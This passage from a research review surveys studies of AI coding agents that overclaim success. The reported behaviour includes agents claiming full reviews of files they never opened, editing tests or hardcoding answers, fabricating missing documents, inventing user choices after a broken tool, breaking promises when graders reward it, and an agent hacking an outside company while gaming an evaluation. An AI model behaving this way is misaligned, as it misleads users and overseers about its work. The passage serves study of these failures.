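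Greenblatt's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he says he often cannot tell a bad motive from a lack of skill. He is also unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the grading of their current training tasks, because a habit learned on some tasks could carry over to others.

Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behavior he saw would be much rarer within a year, and a 45 percent chance that it would virtually disappear. These predictions were for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on work that experts disagree about and no program can check. Most of that year has passed, and agents still overclaim often enough for researchers to build benchmarks around it. But those benchmarks do not use his tasks, so they cannot show whether his predictions were right.

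### A goal that training never tested

An agent could also learn to make false claims of success even if its grader never rewarded one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstate how much of a set of files they reviewed. They suggest goal misgeneralisation as one possible explanation. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. In a well-known case, cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

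If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, "do the task" and "report that the task is done" would earn the same score in every run. The agent could learn either goal, and nobody would notice which it had learned until a user set a task so long or tedious that reporting it done was much easier than doing it.

If Greenblatt is right, the training records should contain false claims that earned high scores, whereas they should contain none if goal misgeneralisation is the whole explanation. A stricter grader would remove the undeserved rewards that Greenblatt suspects, but it would change nothing if the agent never made a false claim in training. In that case the developer would have to add tasks on which the agent fails, so that training could reward it for admitting failure.

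Smyth and colleagues did not test which account is correct. But they point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, which supports Greenblatt's account at least for that model.

A mixed account is more plausible than pure goal misgeneralisation, which is also hard to reconcile with how reinforcement learning works. A model learns little from a task if every attempt earns the same score, so developers need tasks on which some attempts fail. Many programs score an agent's code and ignore its final message, so a false claim of success on a failed task earns the same score as an honest admission. Every successful run, however, reinforces a message that claims success. A model trained this way would never have gained anything by lying, but it would have had far more practice at claiming success than at admitting failure.

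### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can earn high scores through habit without being aware that it is being scored. To test whether models respond to the grader itself, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behavior changed.

They generated thousands of artificial articles, memos and other documents, and trained two copies of a model on them. The documents for one copy described a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. None of them described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then measured how often each copy used a given style and calculated

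rate when the grader wants it and users do not − rate when users want it and the grader does not.

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The method sets the grader against someone else because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might reasonably assume that users wanted it too. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users scored as leaning slightly toward the grader.

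They then tested four snapshots from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. The balance between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. In an early snapshot, the first copy broke its promise 40 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. In a late snapshot, the figures were 87 percent and 9 percent. Whether the late snapshot was more or less honest than the early one therefore depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. A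 test in which the agent could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

Learning to cheat also seems to make models more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues obtained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned during training to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. Its style shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. The artificial documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

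The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. They also do not concern self-assessment. An agent can break a promise it made a few steps earlier without misjudging anything, and in one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the model called its plan "explicit deception". The experiments therefore make it more plausible that training produces knowing misreports, but they provide no evidence that it distorts what a model believes about its work.

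### Passing the tests without doing the task

Reward hacking is a more direct way of looking successful. In an extreme case in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation.

Researchers can measure the tendency with tasks that no honest agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* takes programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. It makes the tests contradict the written description of the task, either by changing the expected answer in one test or by adding a test that conflicts with an existing one. Agents are instructed to put the description first, so any pass is a cheat. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned its expected answer, or created objects that count as equal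 to anything.

Two studies provide newer scores. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used 20 impossible coding tasks.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one answer changed | 76% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting test added | 54% |
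| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one answer changed | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 21.7% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 2.8% |
| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 1.7% |
| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* | GPT-5.6 | 20 impossible coding tasks | 86% |

The studies used different instructions and tools, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model cheats. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same instructions, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time.

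*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on twenty coding tasks and concluded that developers had resolved the cheating that users reported in earlier Claude models. However, the score for Sonnet 5.5 suggests that at least one newer Claude model still cheats.

An agent that cheats may know it has cheated. Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 cheats, and every report disclosed the cheating. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cases, though they had mostly written no messages at all. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, three models clearly explained the conflict in only 27 percent of the runs in which they cheated. GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, so its answers were a poor predictor of its behavior. These studies show that models will satisfy a test at the expense of the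 task, but not that they mistake passing the test for completing the task.

That mistake is more likely when the tests are correct but incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked those features in combination, as the written specification required. The paper defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

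Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models passed nearly all the visible tests. But the gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept the table because it had the higher visible score, a comparison that required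 no motive.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its parts did not share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues count this as part of the reward hacking gap, but they do not consider it deliberate. An agent that built such a database and reported that it worked could have been sincere, since the database had passed every test the agent could see. But the specification said that users would combine the features, so the agent could have tested that itself. We can't tell from the gap whether an agent that skipped this check was avoiding bad news or just didn't think of it.

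## How often agents report work they did not do

To determine whether an agent described its work truthfully, researchers need tasks where they can compare its claims with a record of what it did. Hidden tests can reveal that an agent's code does not work, but they don't check its claims. File reviews suit this comparison well because the transcript shows which files the agent opened. Smyth and colleagues built their benchmark, OverclaimBench, from file reviews.

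### Reviews of unopened files

OverclaimBench has five scenarios. In two, the agent works with text, either turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. In the other three, it works with code, either auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure configuration, or deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. All the tools work, and the files all fit within every model's context, so an agent could read everything. The instructions ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

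Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, so a single search result was enough. They also counted files read by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts to do part of the work.

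A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved and the list of touched files. If the agent had missed some files, the judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have reviewed everything.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. In these incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a complete review 52.8 percent of the time, didn't mention the untouched files 27.5 percent of the time, and admitted the omission 19.6 percent of the time. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading. By that definition, agents were misleading in 80.4 percent of incomplete runs, or about 55 percent of all runs. Counting silence is reasonable because the instructions included a question about scope.

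| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of those: false claim | Of those: silence | Of those: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
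| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually did not mention that its review was incomplete, while Opus 5 always said how much it had covered and was wrong more than half the time.

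These figures are probably too low because the rule for touched files is lenient. An agent that saw one line of each file and claimed to have read them all in full would not count as overclaiming. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3 percent of runs, and in 17.8 percent of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines.

However, these rates apply to long, demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, and made them large and interconnected partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates also depend on a single judge model, which comes from the same family as three of the models it judged.

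OverclaimBench compares agents' reports with their actions, so it does not show what the agents believed. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that has read nearly everything might lose track of one file and honestly report a complete review, but forgetfulness is unlikely to explain the same claim from agents that had read so little. Those agents might have lied, persuaded themselves that a quick look was enough, or ended with a stock phrase about reading every file.

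### What the false claims concealed

An agent could skip some files and still find everything that matters. To check for this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario. They confirmed that a model reported each defect when it read only the relevant files, and did not report the defect after they had removed it.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that didn't mention a gap in their review missed 42 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

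The agents missed defects because they had not read the evidence. They reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and only 1.8 percent when any were missing. A false claim is harmful because it gives the user no reason to look again. Someone deciding whether to release the payments service would think an agent had checked every file.

### Handing the reading to subagents

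If agents skip files because reading them all is tedious, splitting the work among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with three Claude models and three GPT models. They told the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and to do everything itself in the other half.

Agents touched every file more often when they had to delegate to subagents. But when a review was incomplete, the Claude models misled the user more often with subagents than without them, and the GPT models misled the user nearly every time in both conditions. Each of the six models failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of its incomplete delegated reviews.

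This does not prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. Delegation also changed which reviews stayed incomplete, and those may have been the hardest to describe accurately. A main agent that delegates may also believe a subagent's exaggerated claim and repeat it sincerely. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### Coding sessions with real users

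Benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose, so they cannot show how often false reports reach people in ordinary work. Transluce, an AI research lab, looked for such reports in 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from its own staff and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share.

Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the transcript supported. It marked a case as severe if the misreporting was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case against each severe finding and could overturn it. Just under 2 percent of sessions contained a severe case.

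In one of these cases, the agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product and record the decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer to all sixteen questions. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a specific choice. It then saved about a dozen of these choices in a file whose contents other agents would treat as settled. The user, who had never seen a question, asked where the answers had come from.

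Transluce counted one case as overselling, but not as severe. An agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. However, the agent had written the link itself, the update had gone live, and the user could check the link by glancing at the screen.

Transluce also told the judge not to mark a case as severe if the agent seemed to believe its claim and had some basis for it. An agent that talked itself into a convenient conclusion from weak evidence would often meet that description, so the 2 percent figure may leave out the cases most relevant to motivated reasoning. It probably also misses some omissions, which Transluce found harder to detect than false statements because the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing.

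In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They kept 16,118 episodes after a second check. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

In 22.58 percent of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. That is about 3,600 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions, although a single session can contain several. In a typical case, the agent said that part of an interface now worked and the developer replied that it still failed.

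Many of these reports may have been honest mistakes. An agent that tested a button badly and reported that it worked would count as misreporting even if nothing in its transcript contradicted the claim. Tang and colleagues could not identify a cause from the log in nearly half of the misreporting episodes. Their method also leaves out every false report that a developer did not notice or fixed without comment.

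Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of these episodes per developer message fell while misreporting made up a growing share of them, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. Part of the increase in share may come from developers switching to command-line agents, where misreporting accounts for 27 percent of episodes, compared with 20 percent for agents built into code editors. The share also rose within each group, but by too little to rule out chance.

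### Why the rates are so far apart

The 80 percent rate in a benchmark and the 2 percent rate in real use are compatible because they have different denominators. OverclaimBench's 80.4 percent is a share of incomplete reviews, in which the agent always had something to disclose. Transluce's 2 percent is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent did everything it was asked. Tang and colleagues' 22.58 percent is a share of the episodes in which a developer objected.

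A single hypothetical set of sessions could produce all three rates. Suppose agents leave work unfinished in 200 out of 1,000 sessions and mislead the user in 160 of those. Developers notice and object to 40 of the false reports, and they also object to 140 other things. A judge considers 18 of the false reports severe.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports among unfinished tasks | 160 / 200 | 80% |
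| False reports among developers' objections | 40 / 180 | 22% |
| Severe cases among all sessions | 18 / 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Misleading reports among all sessions | 160 / 1,000 | 16% |

Users would probably most want to know the rate in the last row. Of the three studies, Transluce's came closest to measuring it for ordinary work, because its judge also checked every session for milder overselling. The rate of severe cases can't be used instead, because different invented numbers could give the same first three rows and a very different last row. The two studies of real sessions are not fully independent, since both used SWE-chat. Both also cover developers who chose to share their sessions, who may not represent people working on private projects.

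### Broken tools and missing files

Agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing, so an honest agent would have to report a problem. They tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Obstacle | What counted as deceptive | Average rate |
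|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool fails | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting that the download failed | 72.0% |
| The document to download does not exist | Not reporting that the download failed | 60.7% |

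Some agents went further and created the missing document, then presented it as the one the user had asked for. They did this in 22 percent of the tasks without a download tool and 45 percent of the tasks with a nonexistent document. Guo and colleagues did not count a fabricated file if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files but usually labelled them, so its fabrication rate was 5 percent or less.

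Guo and colleagues call a report deceptive if it indicates success when the record of the run indicates failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. In some cases, however, the failure was hard to overlook. One agent searched for the dose of a drug and, according to its log, found none. It then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

Many of the tasks in Guo and colleagues' study required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which left no obvious place to mention a problem. When the researchers removed this requirement, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2 and from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5. Some of the apparent deception may therefore have come from agents following the format too strictly.

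Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered their rates, from 64 to 25 percent, 83 to 50 percent and 78 to 30 percent. The models could evidently report many failures that they had previously left out. They may have detected those failures even without the instruction, or the instruction may have made them check error messages more closely.

### Adding rewards and threats

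If the pursuit of success distorts reports, raising the stakes should distort them more. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds an inducement to deceive. The inducement may be a threat, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between two demands. In one threat, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. The design resembles Kunda and Klein's trivia game, which changed the participants' interests while keeping the evidence the same.

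Claude Fable 5 judged whether each of nine models had behaved deceptively. On a sample of 100 cases, it agreed with the combined verdict of five human reviewers 97 percent of the time. Averaged over the models, the deception rates were:

| Type of task | Plain version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing code that must pass tests | 10% | 37% |
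| Long tasks with changing information | 31% | 87% |

Some models that were honest in the plain version were dishonest under an inducement. On the long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of false reports rose from 1.5 to 48 percent, and Grok 4.5's rose from 3 to nearly 100 percent. Claude Opus 5's rate rose less, from 58 to 83 percent, only because it started so high.

Honest errors should not depend much on what an agent stands to gain, so increases this large are hard to explain as mistakes. But some inducements test more than motive. In one example of conflicting demands, a department requires the agent to keep an assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies may be following the instruction rather than trying to look successful. The coding tasks also mostly measure whether agents exploit tests, not whether they misreport what they did.

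The results provide little evidence about what the agent believed. Xu and colleagues gave the agent access to the relevant facts, so it could always have reported accurately. They did not check whether it still accepted those facts when it reported something else.

In the tool tasks, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and threats produced the least in all seven non-DeepSeek models. When Xu and colleagues added a threat, a conflict and weak checking to a reward, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59 to 19 percent, while its refusals rose from 24 to 57 percent. They suggest that the combination made the manipulation obvious. If so, an ordinary-looking task with a modest reward may be riskier than one with obvious pressure. However, they tested combinations on only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

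### What developers disclose

Developers also publish findings in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic.

Because o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. This may be because a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that such training can have narrow effects. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less deceptive, reported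 every case in which the requested document did not exist but concealed 62.5 percent of the file-reading tool's failures.

Anthropic's more recent system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives mixed evidence. It describes the model as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", referring to cases where a business uses the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, to tell it to assert things it knows to be false. This is closer to the conflicting demands in Xu and colleagues' work than to an agent exaggerating its own work. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1, but that does not rule out isolated false claims, such as saying it read a file when it had not.

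Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer reports are easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers misaligned behavior in general, so the drop in false reports may be larger or smaller. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that the model has lower monitorability than Sol, meaning that an observer can detect its misbehavior less easily. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior that the monitor missed.

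## How agents rate their own work

An agent's report that it finished a task doesn't show how sure it is, so researchers can ask it for a number, such as the probability that a fix works, and compare that with what happened. They assess these numbers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the tasks it gives an 80 percent chance will succeed. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures. Researchers often measure it as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

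An agent can have good calibration and no discrimination. If 35 percent of its fixes work and it gives every fix a 35 percent chance of working, its calibration is perfect, but its estimates are useless for finding the bad fixes.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of hard programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success.

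Before the work, this assessor saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the run so far. Afterward, it saw the task and the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). It could read files at every stage but could not run tests.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
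| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30 percent.

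The assessors were also poor at telling successes from failures. After the work, their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Before the work it was slightly higher, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the assessors had less information. With only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Beforehand, the assessor warned that the agent might not find the exact name of a setting and gave it a 45 percent chance of success. An assessor that read the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82 percent chance, but the patch failed.

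Confidence fell during the work in 97 percent of Claude's runs and 71 percent of GPT's. This was not a useful warning, because confidence did not fall more in the runs that were going to fail. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. By the three-quarter mark Claude's assessor had become too pessimistic, but its average confidence jumped back to 61 percent once the patch was finished. One likely reason is that a finished patch looks tidy and shows none of the struggle that produced it.

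### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Kaddour and colleagues also told some assessors to search for flaws before giving an estimate. In one task, an agent added a single line so that a library catalogue would return a new identifier, but this patch failed too. The ordinary assessor thought the line looked right and gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The assessor told to look for bugs followed the data further, found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 percent.

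On average, the instruction lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points. When most patches fail, lower estimates are better calibrated even if the assessor has learned nothing, so the researchers compared the drops for successful and failed patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, and its AUROC did not improve, so its calibration gain came only from a nearly uniform shift. A simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt.

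The instruction may have had a larger effect on the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Their AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The wording of a question can matter even when nobody cares about the answer. An assessor asked whether a patch is correct may look for signs that it is, just as someone asking "Is my date nice?" looks for niceness in Kunda's example. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found another effect of wording. Models' ratings of their own confidence and ability were almost always too optimistic, but their ratings of the effort a task would take predicted success more accurately.

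### Overconfidence without a stake

These results show overconfidence but not motivated reasoning, because the assessor was a separate instance that had not written the patch and had nothing to gain from its success. In a small check on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own model's patches an average 74 percent chance of success and Gemini's 51 percent, while Gemini gave its own 72 percent and GPT's 91 percent. Only GPT favored its own patches, but both models were overconfident about both sets.

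An agent whose mistakes nearly all lean toward success is therefore not necessarily motivated, since an assessor with no stake leaned the same way.

Late-2026 models also err toward approval when they review other agents' code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches to Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a manual check. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. At the highest of three effort settings, Opus accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches, Sonnet 49 percent and Haiku 51 percent. At the lowest setting, they accepted 67, 65 and 78 percent, respectively. Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted 59 percent of the wrong patches but rejected only 9 percent of the correct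 ones.

Some of this lopsidedness arises because the researchers chose wrong patches that looked right. And for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers. The researchers asked for verdicts, not probabilities, so the study does not measure calibration directly.

A model might be too optimistic about its own work without favoring any particular answer. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) had an agent write code to operate a company's business software, and the agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. In one run, it made up a rule that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge and wrote working code based on it. Bad business decisions don't produce error messages the way bad code usually does. The paper suggests that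 training with so much feedback about code may teach a model to treat a program that runs as a finished task.

Agents that rate their own work as they go don't necessarily judge it better. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small Qwen model at every step how likely it was to finish its task. Its predictions had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments, although training for calibration raised this to between 0.68 and 0.85. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, and proposed that agents have an incentive to justify actions they have committed to. But Kaddour and colleagues' assessors were overconfident about patches they had never committed to. To find out whether commitment adds to overconfidence, researchers need to have a model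 judge the same work both as its own and as somebody else's.

### The same patch as the model's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate patches under different conditions. In the baseline condition, the researchers put a patch in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" condition, the patch was in the model's last turn, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the "same turn" condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

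Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as one's own. The action is the same in both cases, so its quality cannot explain the difference in rating.

Khullar and colleagues tested how well the models' ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones. They used bugs from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to fix, and ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked. Separation was almost perfect in the baseline condition, with an AUROC of 0.99, but fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. Ratings rose most for wrong patches, where strictness mattered most, perhaps partly because correct patches already had high ratings and so had less room to rise.

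A new conversation is not enough to make a model a good judge. Kaddour and colleagues' assessors also worked in new conversations and did little better than guessing, so the patches behind Khullar and colleagues' 0.99 must have been much easier to judge.

The bias also affected judgments of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that tricked models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 forwarded confidential documents to outsiders. It sometimes rated the risk of this action 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the action appeared in its own turn. The opposite shift, with a higher risk rating for its own action, was five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently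 reduce the bias.

Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. On a ten-point scale, its average rating typically changed by no more than half a point when the baseline prompt named the model itself as the author instead of another model. Placing another model's patch where the model's own would appear also had little effect, at least for code. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches this way. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the problem.

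The effect is not universal. When the researchers presented essays from other sources as the models' own, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly than in the baseline condition. The experiments were short and simple, so they don't show how large the bias is after hours of work.

### Motive, consistency or familiarity

A motive to succeed would explain why the bias is strongest for a model's own work, and perhaps why it is strongest for failures, where an honest rating is least welcome. But a model with such a motive should also rate a patch more favorably when told that the patch is its own. In Kunda and Klein's trivia game, hearing which side the other player was on was enough to bias people's judgments. Being told that it wrote a patch may convince a model less than seeing the patch in its own turn, in which case the weak effect of labels would not rule out a motive.

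The leniency may instead come from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text. Language models learn to write text that fits what came before, and training data probably contain few conversations in which an assistant hands over work and immediately calls it broken. This would explain why the work's position in the conversation matters more than a label. However, it also predicts the same leniency toward another model's patch in the same position. That mostly did not appear for code, but it did appear in a set of computer-use scenarios, such as dealing with scam emails, where the judging model had not produced any of the actions.

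Familiarity is a third possible explanation. Earlier research attributed some of models' preference for their own writing to its predictability, since models tend to give higher scores to text they assign a high probability. But a model's own patch should also be familiar in a new conversation, where the bias is absent by definition. Familiarity could therefore contribute only if it affected ratings more when the patch was in the model's own turn.

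Reasonable confidence in one's own ability cannot explain the results either. If a model had good grounds to trust its own patches, being told that it wrote a patch would give it the same grounds, and it would have no reason to raise its ratings most for the patches that were wrong.

The evidence best fits some combination, in which a model recognises its own work and then continues in the same direction. Khullar and colleagues think recognition is involved but do not claim to know the mechanism. A more direct test for motive would leave the patch in the model's own turn and vary whether the model gains from a high or low rating. Probes of the model's activations could also help show whether it registers the fault while giving the patch a high score.

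### Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and these judges tend to favor their own answers. This tendency, called self-preference, is harder to interpret than self-attribution bias because the model's own answer may be better.

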